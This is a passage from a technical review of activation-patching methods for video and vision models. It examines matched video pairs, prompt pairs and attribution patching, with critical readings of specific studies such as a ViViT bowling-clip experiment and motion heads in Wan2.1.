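| Drawn shapes, plain background | 25% | 27.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Cutouts, plain background | 25% | 23.4% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Drawn shapes, photograph behind | 25% | 26.9% | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| Cutouts, photograph behind | 25% | 25.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| Real: Something-Something-V2 | 50% | 52.2% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
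| Real: KTH | 50% | 50.3% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| Real: TOMATO | 19% | 26.8% | 35.8% | 38.1% |

Training on simple animations helped with real footage, but accuracy fell with more complex objects and backgrounds. The researchers compared the average activations for each direction of motion. In late layers, the average for "left" pointed the same way in activation space for all four kinds of synthetic video, but the signal was weaker in the more complex ones. Restoring its strength raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points, so the signal can affect the answer. Some improvement was to be expected, though, because the test used each clip's correct direction of motion to choose which signal to strengthen.

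In patching, a weaker signal narrows the gap between source and target, so the same background noise affects recovery more. A component that stands out with drawn shapes may be hard to detect in real footage even if it has the same function in both.

Models also did much worse on IntPhys 2 than on the original IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 fell from 87% to 58% and its predecessor, V-JEPA, from 98% to 54%, while people scored 96% on IntPhys 2. Greater realism is only one reason, since IntPhys 2 also has moving cameras and hides objects for longer. Still, the drop means that a pair of simple IntPhys clips can pass the test of changing the model's output when a similar pair in a realistic scene would fail.

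Physical information may also be easiest to read at a different depth in natural video. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained probes on IntPhys 2 and on Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark with more natural footage. In V-JEPA 2, a linear probe classified both videos correctly in 48% of the natural pairs, while a probe that could compare tokens over time did so in 94%. Both probes worked best at the last of the 40 layers, although Punzo and colleagues tested only four depths. Joseph and colleagues found that the information peaked in the middle of the network for the original IntPhys clips. A researcher who used those clips to choose which layers to patch could therefore miss the layers that matter most in natural video.

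## Filming, editing or generating near-identical videos

Real footage avoids the gap between simulated and natural video, but nobody can film an event twice with one fact changed and every other pixel the same. Researchers can carefully film two takes, look for existing clips that nearly match, or use a generative model to make one or both clips. One patching study has used a pair of real clips, and its problems show what a better experiment would need.

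### A strike and a gutter ball

Chereddy used two 10-second bowling clips, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. The model was a 12-layer ViViT trained on Kinetics-400, a set of clips each labelled with one of 400 human actions. The set has a label for "bowling" but none for a strike or a miss, and Chereddy wanted to know whether the model represents the outcome anyway.

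The model labelled both clips "bowling", with a logit of 17.0 for the strike and 16.5 for the gutter ball. Even a patch that transferred the outcome perfectly would have no answer to change. Chereddy therefore measured the difference between the two runs inside the model:

D = a_strike − a_gutter

where a stands for the activations at a given layer. The average length of D more than tripled, from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer. Chereddy interprets this as the model amplifying a signal for success or failure.

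To find where the signal comes from, Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. The recovery score compares the resulting change in the last layer's activations with D at that layer.

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% |
| 6 | 44% | 49% |
| 7 | 40% | 43% |
| 8 | 38% | 42% |
| 9 | 44% | 59% |
| 10 | 48% | 43% |

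Because no single block recovered the whole signal, Chereddy concludes that the circuit is distributed. Chereddy also concludes that attention blocks gather evidence and MLP blocks compose it into a representation of the outcome. But the MLP blocks lead by only five points on average, and they are behind at layer 10. With only one pair of clips, we can't tell whether a gap of that size would appear in others.

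### A score that ignores direction

The recovery score has a more basic problem. If P is the change that a patch causes in the last layer, the score is

± |P| / |D|

with a plus sign if P · D is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. The formula compares the lengths of the two changes but uses almost nothing about their directions. A projection would measure how far the patch moves the activations towards the strike run:

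(P · D) / |D|² = (|P| / |D|) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between P and D. The robot study used the same kind of measure for the path of an arm. The next table compares the two scores for a patch whose change is exactly as long as D.

| Angle between P and D | Chereddy's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 60° | 100% | 50% |
| 89° | 100% | 2% |
| 91° | −100% | −2% |

This model's token vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always within about 4° of a right angle. A patch that merely disturbed the model could score 50% or −50%, depending on which side of 90° its angle fell.

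All 14 scores in Chereddy's table are positive, so the patches probably pushed the activations somewhat towards the strike run, but the scores don't show how far. They add up to 672%, although some double counting is normal because patching an early block also changes the later ones.

The growth of D is also hard to interpret. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors usually get longer with depth, and the vectors for any two clips may move apart. Comparing two strikes on different lanes would test this. If the distance between them also tripled, we could infer little about the outcome from D's growth.

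Chereddy's own probe is evidence of superficial differences, because it separated the two runs perfectly from layer 0 on, before the model could have computed what happened to the ball. Chereddy calls the probe a "fingerprint scanner" and argues that D must reflect something more abstract because it grows in later layers. But superficial differences can persist into later layers, and the length of D combines them with every other difference between the runs.

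Zeroing the tokens that contributed most to "bowling" hardly lowered that label's score in either clip. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the outcome signal is separate from the classification. But the test measured only the model's labels, not whether D had changed.

Chereddy acknowledges that the study covers one pair of clips and one model, and that the circuit may depend on features of these clips, such as background textures, but still holds that the result proves the existence of "hidden cognition" and is enough to question the safety of deployed systems. If background textures could explain the difference, though, the experiment hasn't shown that the model represents the outcome.

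### What a sound repeat would need

Repeating the experiment would require videos of many strikes and gutter balls from different lanes, and a measure that responds to the outcome. One option is to use a vision-language model that can answer "Did the ball hit the pins?" and measure the usual logit difference. Another is to keep ViViT, train a probe on its last layer to predict the outcome in some lanes, and test it on others. If a similar probe at layer 0 also worked on the test lanes, the outcome would be predictable from something visible before any real processing, such as the camera angle.

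Control patches between clips with the same outcome would show how much of an effect comes from other differences. Suppose copying an MLP block's activations from a strike clip into a gutter clip moves the probe's score 30% of the way to "strike". If copying them from another gutter clip moves it 26% of the way, only about 4 points are likely to reflect the outcome. The ball would also have to reach the pins in the same tubelet in both clips, and the researcher would need to patch in both directions.

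More closely matched pairs would make all of this easier. Two throws by the same bowler in one recording share the lane, the lighting and usually the camera position. Several recent collections contain pairs matched at least this closely, though their makers built them to test or train models, not for patching.

### Separate takes and matched clips

In *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made 600 pairs of short videos meant to show the same things and differ only in how events unfold. They had GPT-5 write paired descriptions, such as a girl in a park who gradually speeds up and one who gradually slows down. Each pair has two questions, and each question has a different answer for each video.

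People filmed 58% of the videos specifically to make these pairs. Another 24% came from the internet, with the two videos in each pair taken from different moments of the same recording, and 18% came from simulators. Two reviewers checked that each pair had matching objects and backgrounds, differed only in the intended property, and had clear questions. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if both reviewers approved it on every point.

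Reviewers can check only for differences that people notice. In two takes of someone holding a cup, they may miss that the hand starts a few centimetres higher or the sleeve folds differently. Some differences are unavoidable. If a girl speeds up in one video and slows down in the other, her position will also differ.

As with pairs of separate photographs, such differences should largely cancel out over many pairs if they are unrelated to the answer. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that they are unrelated. They counted a pair as solved only if the model answered both questions correctly for both videos, which would happen 6.3% of the time by guessing. GPT-5 solved 46.3% of the pairs when given one frame per second, but only 4.5% from a single random frame and 3.0% from shuffled frames. So the still content doesn't seem to reveal the answers, at least to GPT-5.

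Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) is much larger, with 55,000 questions from nine sources, including first-person footage, robot recordings and tests of intuitive physics (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025, *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*). The two videos in a pair look similar and share a question but have opposite answers. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models on a subset of about 5,000 items, the videos were paired automatically.

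Automatic pairing makes it possible to build a large collection, but how closely the paired videos match probably depends on their source. Two robot recordings can differ in the position of every object, while two simulated physics clips may be identical until the event being studied. Researchers could start patching with the sources that match best, then check whether their findings hold for the others.

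Measuring how similar two videos are to the model would also help. *From Priors to Perception* (2026), which trains video models on pairs with similar scenes and different outcomes, provides one indication by comparing the changes each video would make to the model's parameters during training. These changes were more similar for matched pairs than for random pairs from the same category. The comparison could flag pairs that look alike to people but not to the model, though it doesn't show which differences remain.

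### Two versions of one recording

Both members of a pair can also come from the same recording. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 video generators on 1,232 real videos, each played forwards and backwards. These models learn to remove noise from videos, so Xie and colleagues added identical noise to both versions and compared how well each model removed it. A larger error on the reversed version suggests that the model assigns it a lower probability. By chance, the reversed version would have the larger error for half of the videos.

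Reversal changes the direction of time and the order of cause and effect together. A car cruising along a road looks only slightly odd in reverse, but a shattered vase that reassembles itself also breaks a causal rule. Xie and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model sort the videos into causal and non-causal ones, and calculated

causal score = (share of causal videos with more error in reverse) − (the same share for non-causal videos)

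The generators LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo were among the best at telling forward from reversed videos but had poor causal scores. They may have learned what motion usually looks like without learning what causes what.

The same subtraction would be useful in patching. If a component has as much effect on the car videos as on the vase videos, it probably responds to backward motion in general. A component with a much larger effect on the vase videos would be a better candidate for representing causes, although the two groups could differ in other ways, such as the amount of movement.

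*V-JEPA-LM* goes beyond reversal, with 14 ways to turn public videos into questions whose answers follow from how a program altered or combined the clips. The resulting training data has 509,000 rows from 33 sources, and 29% of the rows come with a version of the same clip that has a different answer. The table shows five of the constructions and what else would change in a patching pair.

| Construction | Possible answers | Rows with a partner | What else changes |
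|---|---|---|---|
| An action played backwards | Open or close | 3% | All other motion also runs backwards |
| One clip shown twice at once, at different speeds | Faster, same or slower | 0% | The frames on show at each moment |
| One action repeated | Number of repeats | 86% | Number of visible joins |
| A clip cut short | Complete or incomplete | 5% | The final state |
| A moving crop of still footage | Direction of camera movement | 0% | Which parts of the scene are visible |

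Researchers can still use constructions with low figures, because a program can make the missing video in a pair. For example, if a video shows a faster and a slower copy of the same clip, swapping their positions reverses the answer to which one is faster. Both versions contain the same two copies, but the tokens at a given position no longer match because the copies have moved.

### Generated actions

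*V-JEPA-LM* can only rearrange or alter existing footage. In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) generated clips that start from the same frame of a real video and continue with different actions. They asked Anthropic's Claude to propose several actions that could plausibly follow that frame. For each action, an image editor produced a final frame, with up to five attempts to get the action right and preserve the scene. A video generator then filled in about three seconds between the first and last frames.

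Because the same system generates both videos, they should contain similar kinds of artefact. This is an advantage over comparing a real clip with an edited one, where only the edited clip has traces of editing. But the artefacts won't be identical. A generator may render a hand closing a drawer convincingly while distorting a hand lifting a lamp, and a patch would then transfer the distortion along with the action. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to rely on such artefacts.

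Ten people reviewed each of 300 samples. They judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. They rated the visual quality of 67% of the samples as good or excellent and 12% as poor or very poor. A patching study would have to remove the mislabelled pairs, because including them in the average would dilute the effect.

The shared first frame is a useful check if the model's first tubelet contains only that frame, because any differences between the two runs at that frame's tokens must then come from later frames. With two-frame tubelets, the first token already includes some of the generated motion.

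### Temporal twins

*Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) has the most thorough controls of these collections. The study tests whether vision-language models warn of road accidents because they recognise the hazard. It uses 207 dashcam clips of real accidents, each in five versions called temporal twins:

- the original
- the original re-encoded in the editor's format, resolution and frame rate
- an "identity" edit, which is a null edit of the clip
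- a version that changes the colour of the vehicle or person involved in the accident
- a version that removes that vehicle or person and fills in the background.

The main comparison is between recolouring and removal, because both leave editing traces in the same part of the frame. The next table gives the median share of pixels that changed noticeably from the original, inside and outside a box around the vehicle or person.

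| Edit | Inside the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 11% | 6% |
| Recolour | 45% | 7% |
| Removal | 44% | 7% |

Almost all the change outside the box comes from running the editor, whichever edit it makes. The original and the removal version would therefore differ slightly across the whole scene. Pairing the removal version with a recoloured one balances the amount of change, although the changes themselves may differ.

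The editor also shifted the timing slightly. *Same Clip, Different Moment* matched each sampled moment to the edited frame with the most similar background, and 97.7% of the 41,337 frames were within one original frame of the intended time. But the remaining errors were spread across many clips, so only 52 of the 207 twins stayed within one frame throughout. These errors matter little when a model answers a question about five seconds of video, but they matter more when a researcher copies individual tokens.

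Removing the hazard lowered the share of clips that received a warning half a second before impact by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Two people checked the edits in 100 twins. Warnings fell by 17 to 77 points where the hazard had been successfully removed, while failed removals had no effect. This supports the claim that the models respond to the hazard and not to traces of the editor.

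Even when a tool removes an object cleanly, the video can still contain clues that the object was there. If another driver swerved to avoid the motorcyclist, the swerve remains after the motorcyclist is removed, just as the dominoes still fell after a tool removed the middle tiles. A patch might then have little effect because the model can infer danger from the swerve.

### How many pairs a model can answer

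For patching with a logit difference, the model has to answer correctly on both members of a pair. The reported scores therefore limit how many pairs a researcher can use. They also include lucky guesses. With two options, guessing gets both members right 25% of the time, so if s is the reported score and k the share of pairs that the model really answers,

s = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), which gives k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

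The table applies this to open-weight models, because patching requires access to a model's activations. The MVP scores come from *V-JEPA-LM*, and the estimates assume these scores hold for all of the roughly 27,500 pairs. For TimeBlind, each of the two questions about a pair counts as one comparison.

| Collection and model | Comparisons | Both videos right | Usable at most | Allowing for guesses |
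|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP, Qwen3-VL-8B | 27,500 | 41.8% | 11,500 | 6,200 |
| MVP, Molmo2-8B | 27,500 | 43.4% | 11,900 | 6,700 |
| MVP, V-JEPA-LM-8B (Qwen3) | 27,500 | 58.1% | 16,000 | 12,100 |
| TimeBlind, Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,200 | 34.5% | 410 | 150 |
| TimeBlind, Molmo2-8B | 1,200 | 41.0% | 490 | 260 |

The true numbers probably lie between the last two columns. The correction assumes that a model guesses separately for each video, but a model that can't distinguish the two videos often gives the same answer for both and so gets exactly one right. Molmo2 answered 68.7% of TimeBlind trials correctly. If its answers to the two videos were independent, it would have got both right at least 47% of the time, but it did so only 41% of the time.

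TimeBlind's second question helps to remove lucky guesses. Molmo2 answered both questions correctly for both videos in 31.2% of the pairs, or about 187 of 600. Most of these pairs are about which event occurred. Molmo2 scored 55.4% on pairs of that kind, 18.6% on those about properties of events, such as speed or force, and 18.8% on those about relations between events. With about 200 pairs of each kind, this leaves roughly 110, 37 and 38 pairs. Force is only one of several properties, so a study of how a model represents it might have fewer than ten pairs to use.

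Changing the frame rate can help a model solve more pairs. Raising it from one frame per second to five increased the share of pairs that Qwen3-VL-235B fully solved from 25.8% to 35.0%, but at ten the share fell to 26.5%. Molmo2 hardly benefited. Gemini 3 Pro reached 56.2% at five frames per second, but its weights aren't public. Newer models may do better.

The results for the other collections don't include the share of pairs with both answers right, but they give rough limits. InternVL3-9B chose the right action for 65.3% of CounterVid's multiple-choice questions, so it must be right on both clips in 31% to 65% of pairs. The training data has about 2,900 multiple-choice pairs in which the video changes, so between 900 and 1,900 should be usable, before removing any with wrong labels.

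For the temporal twins, warnings fell by 16 to 62 percentage points depending on the model, so at least 34 to 129 of the 207 clips went from a warning to none. YoCausal has no questions, so a patching study would use the difference in error between the two versions. If a generator had more error on the reversed version in 60% of videos, when guessing would give 50%, the excess would correspond to about 250 of the 1,232 videos.

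No published study appears to have patched activations between the two videos in a pair from any of these collections. Punzo and colleagues used MVP to probe video encoders rather than patch them. They converted its questions into a judgement of whether each video was physically plausible, because attaching a language model would have required more training, and the test would no longer have measured the encoder alone. *V-JEPA-LM* removes directions that encode speed from a model's image tokens, but doesn't replace them with those from a matched clip.

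That experiment could now be done with very few failed pairs. The 2-billion-parameter V-JEPA-LM, whose weights are public, answered 98.7% of questions about unfamiliar speed ratios correctly, so it should be right on both members of at least 97% of pairs. A model of the same design trained without the special data answered at chance, and gave the same answer to a clip and its altered-speed version 89% of the time. Any route that patching found might therefore exist only because of the special training, as with the model that Lee and colleagues trained on direction of motion.

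## Keeping the pixels fixed and changing the text

Many vision models also take text, so a researcher can make a pair without editing the image. They can ask two questions about one photograph, give a robot two instructions in one scene, or give a generator two prompts and the same starting noise. Because only the words change, as when "the Eiffel Tower" is replaced with "the Colosseum", the edit leaves no seams or flicker.

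However, patching can't detect the role of anything that is the same in both runs, and here every pixel is. The vision encoder usually has no access to the question, so its activations are identical in both runs. If the image comes before the question and each token attends only to earlier ones, the image tokens' activations are also identical at every layer of the language model. Copying these activations between runs changes nothing, however much the answer depends on them. This happened in two of the three models in the earlier robot study when only the instruction changed.

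Prompt pairs can therefore show how a model uses the text, or how it chooses between the image and what it learned in training, but not how it computes colour, shape or motion from pixels.

### The colour here and the usual colour

Lietzow and colleagues used prompt pairs with recoloured photographs, such as one of a blue strawberry. They asked "What color is this strawberry here?", where the right answer was blue, and "What color is a strawberry usually?", where it was red. Five models answered the first question well but often gave the altered colour in answer to the second. Their accuracy on the second question was 18% to 56%, compared with 92% to 96% when the photograph showed the usual colour. Keeping only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly left 73 to 212 of the 467, depending on the model.

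Lietzow and colleagues copied activations at the last token, where the answer forms. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from layer 12 on, copying the residual stream from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed at least half of the answers. Copying in the opposite direction did so only at layer 31, the last layer. In the other four models, copying from "here" into "usually" also reached this level earlier than the reverse, by 3 to 12 layers. They conclude that the models output the visible colour by default and need additional processing to output the usual one.

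Counting changed answers can exaggerate this asymmetry. Suppose the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue" is +1 in the "usually" run and −5 in the "here" run. A patch that closes a fifth of this 6-point gap moves the "usually" run to −0.2, which changes its answer to "blue", but moves the "here" run only to −3.8, which leaves its answer as "blue". The models' poor accuracy on the "usually" question suggests that their correct answers to it often had small margins. Recovery, which accounts for the size of the gap, also rose earlier when patching from "here" into "usually", so margins probably don't explain the whole difference.

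Lietzow and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and found 8 to 24 heads per model with unusually high recovery. When they set the outputs of all these heads to zero at the last token, 68% to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question switched to the visible colour. Fewer than 8% of the answers to the "here" question changed.

The paper describes the heads as both necessary and sufficient for giving the usual colour, but the patching results support only the claim that they are necessary. Copying one head's output from the "usually" run into the "here" run changed at most 2.6% of answers. The much higher figures, 27% to 74%, come from copying in the opposite direction, which produces the visible colour.

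As a check, they repeated the search, keeping the question fixed and switching the image between the original and recoloured versions. The table shows how many answers changed when they removed the heads found with each kind of pair.

| Model | Prompt pairs: "usually" | Prompt pairs: "here" | Image pairs: "usually" | Image pairs: "here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
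| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues say the check supports their conclusion, because even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% from the prompt pairs. But in the first three models the pattern reversed: removing the heads found with image pairs changed more answers about the visible colour than about the usual one. A search with prompt pairs alone would not have shown how much these heads matter for reporting what is in the image.

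The heads found with prompt pairs don't seem specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on 42 images with other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Between 17 and 33 of these images were usable, depending on the model. The search found 66 of the original 74 heads again, which suggests that the heads help determine whether a model's answer follows the image or its learned knowledge.

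Some of the heads might still respond only to the wording of the question. Lietzow and colleagues propose testing this by pairing each of the two questions with each of the two images. For the ordinary strawberry, the answer to both questions is "red". If switching questions affects a head as much with this image as with the blue strawberry, the head is probably responding to the wording and not to the conflict.

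### Changing a robot's instructions

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied the same idea to two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 moments from recordings of ten simulated tasks, kept the camera images and changed the instruction in one of five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
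- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- removing the instruction.

Because the images are recordings, this method works at any moment of a task, whereas the earlier robot study could build clean pairs only for the first moment. But midway through a recording, the arm is already moving towards the original object, so the new instruction may conflict with the images.

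Wulff and Cangelosi patched activations in the action expert, the part of each model that generates movement, and measured the error between the predicted movement and the recorded one. Changing "left plate" to "right plate" raises this error whether the model correctly moves toward the right plate or the change merely disrupts its movement. They acknowledge that their results show that language influences the action, but not that the model interprets the instruction correctly.

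The synonym condition is much like a null edit of a photograph because it changes the wording but not the task. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same estimated effect as using a synonym, so much of the effect of changing a noun may have little to do with which object it names. Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects, especially in early layers.

A prompt pair also needs an instruction that affects what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that the instruction's effect depends on the scene. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 93% to 6% on tasks where the scene didn't reveal the goal, but only from 91% to 32% on tasks where the scene made the goal clearer. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96% of trials on the clearer tasks without an instruction, so patching between its runs with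 and without one would have little difference to recover.

When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet probes distinguished the kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model that took instructions. So the prompt is easy to decode from the activations even when it barely affects behaviour.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Wulff and Cangelosi patched only some layers directly. For the rest they used attribution patching, a shortcut that Nanda introduced for language models. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component tested. Attribution patching instead calculates how sensitive the output measure M is to each activation, and assumes that this sensitivity stays constant as the activation changes:

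estimated effect = (a_source − a_target) · ∇M

Here ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation a, computed in the target run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

The estimate is exact if M changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose instead that M = a², with a = 1 in the target and a = 3 in the source. Patching raises M from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. In other cases the estimate can have the wrong sign.

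*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured these errors in language models, across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. On the John and Mary task, one GPT-2 head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect as 4.4 times too small.

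Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which may respond differently to a large change than to a small one. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes, makes the a² example exact. For GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, this correction cut the average error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps cut the error to 3%. But for Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. They recommend using the size of the correction to flag doubtful estimates.

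The shortcut's reliability also varied between the two robot models. The correlation between its estimates and the effects of actual patches was 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed a direction, the estimates for four of π0.5's layers were close to zero, while actual patches had a clear negative effect, as one would expect if restoring the original instruction reduces the error. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about which layers of π0.5 use the instruction.

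### Two prompts and the same noise

An image or video generator starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. Using the same noise for two prompts gives the generator identical visual input at the first step. After that, the partly formed images differ, so a patch at step 20 may also transfer differences that built up over the previous 19 steps.

One way to avoid this is to run both prompts on the same partly formed image at each step. *TPD* (2026) does this to steer a video generator, comparing the generator's predictions for a full prompt with those for one that omits the later events. *TPD* doesn't patch activations, but the same setup would keep the visual input fixed in a patching experiment.

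The timing of a patch matters too, because a prompt can change some features only early in generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched partway through to one that asked for an old person. Across five image generators, they had to introduce weather, season and colour early, but could still change age and gender in the middle. A patch carrying weather information could therefore fail late in generation because the image is already settled.

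Changing "above" to "below" in a prompt can also alter the vectors that the text encoder produces for other words. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators to draw two shapes in a stated arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. In a version that gave each word a fixed random vector, one attention head read the word for the arrangement. Removing that head lowered the accuracy of the arrangement from 67% to 33%. With T5, a pretrained text encoder, the generator read the arrangement and the objects from a single token, because T5 had already mixed information between words.

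Activation differences inside the generator can also be uneven across the image. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) changed one attribute of a prompt at a time, such as how curly someone's hair is, and kept the noise the same. A few of the 4,096 image patches had activation differences at least 100 times as large as the median. Their positions depended on the image and the noise, not on the attribute. A sum of squared differences over the whole image would mostly reflect these few patches.

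### Measuring motion in Wan2.1

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, looked for the attention heads that control motion in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open-weight video generator. Their main prompt described a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. The text enters the model through cross-attention, in which video tokens attend to the words of the prompt. The model has 30 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each, so they had 360 heads to test.

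A language model has output tokens for "left" and "right", so a logit difference can measure which one it makes more likely. At each step, Wan2.1 instead outputs a velocity, a set of numbers describing how to change the noisy video. No part of this velocity corresponds to the ball's direction or speed, so Li and colleagues had to construct a measure, which they narrowed in three ways.

First, they used only the first 5 of the 50 denoising steps, testing each one separately. At the start, attention to the word "basketball" was scattered. It then gathered in several possible places in each frame, and by about step 5 it had settled on the ball's final path. Second, they counted only positions where the ball ends up, which they located from attention to "basketball" at the end of generation. Third, they compared the velocity with the part that comes from the prompt:

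L = Σ u(p) · [u_prompt(p) − u_no prompt(p)]

The sum runs over the positions p in the ball's region, and u is the velocity during the intervention. The bracketed term is the difference between Wan2.1's normal predictions with and without the prompt, both for the same noisy video. This difference stays fixed, so L falls if an intervention weakens the prompt's influence on that region.

The two predictions in the bracket form a prompt pair, but Li and colleagues didn't copy activations between them. In their appendix, they explain patching using the contrasting sentences "The kids on the beach" and "The kid on the beach". For Wan2.1, however, they replaced each head's output with its average over all positions in the video, a method called mean ablation that needs no second prompt. They estimated its effect with attribution patching, which avoids a separate run for each of the 360 heads at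 each of the five steps.

The experiment therefore tests what would happen if a head sent the same information to every position, not what distinguishes a falling ball from a rising one. A head that makes the ball orange could score highly, because the prompt's influence on the ball's region includes colour.

### Removing the heads

To check the estimates, Li and colleagues sorted the heads into four groups by estimated contribution and by how much of a head's attention to "basketball" fell on the ball's final path during the first ten steps. They then set each group's outputs to zero throughout generation.

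| Attention on the final path | Estimated contribution | Effect of removing the group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The ball stopped moving, but not if layers 0 and 1 were left intact |
| Low | High | Shape and path stayed the same |
| High | High | The path collapsed |
| High | Low | The starting position shifted slightly |

The second group of heads had high estimated contributions, but removing it did not change the ball's motion. When Li and colleagues removed both groups, except for the heads in layers 0 and 1, only the ball's size changed noticeably. They conclude that the second group affects static content such as appearance. This is consistent with the group's high estimated contributions, because the measure combines the ball's appearance with its motion.

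The first group shows the opposite problem, since it contained heads with low estimates whose removal stopped the ball. The gradient estimate may have been too small for those early layers, as it often was in π0.5. The two tests also differ. Each estimate is for replacing one head's output with its average at one step, whereas the removals set the outputs of whole groups of heads to zero at all 50 steps, and heads that have little effect individually can have a large effect together.

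Li and colleagues judged the effects by looking at the videos. They report that the grouping held in most other cases they tried, including a wooden block sliding down a slope.

A true prompt pair for Wan2.1 could contrast a ball rolling left with one rolling right. At each early step, a researcher would run both prompts on the same noisy video, copy a head's output from one run to the other, and measure how far the patched run's predicted velocity moves towards the source run's. The robot study made the same kind of measurement with the path of an arm. This comparison would cancel much of what the two prompts share, including the ball's colour, and show which heads pass on the direction word.

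Changing the text wouldn't explain why some of the generated motion is physically impossible. With one random seed, a basketball prompt produced a realistic bounce, but with another the ball bounced in mid-air and then stopped. The text was identical, so the difference came from the starting noise. Li and colleagues trace the failure to self-attention, through which the video tokens exchange information. Because of RoPE, tokens attend most to nearby positions in other frames, so if the ball settles too high in one frame, it can end up too high in the next. Weakening this preference during the first five steps raised Wan2.1's physical plausibility score on a 343-prompt benchmark from 29% to 40%.
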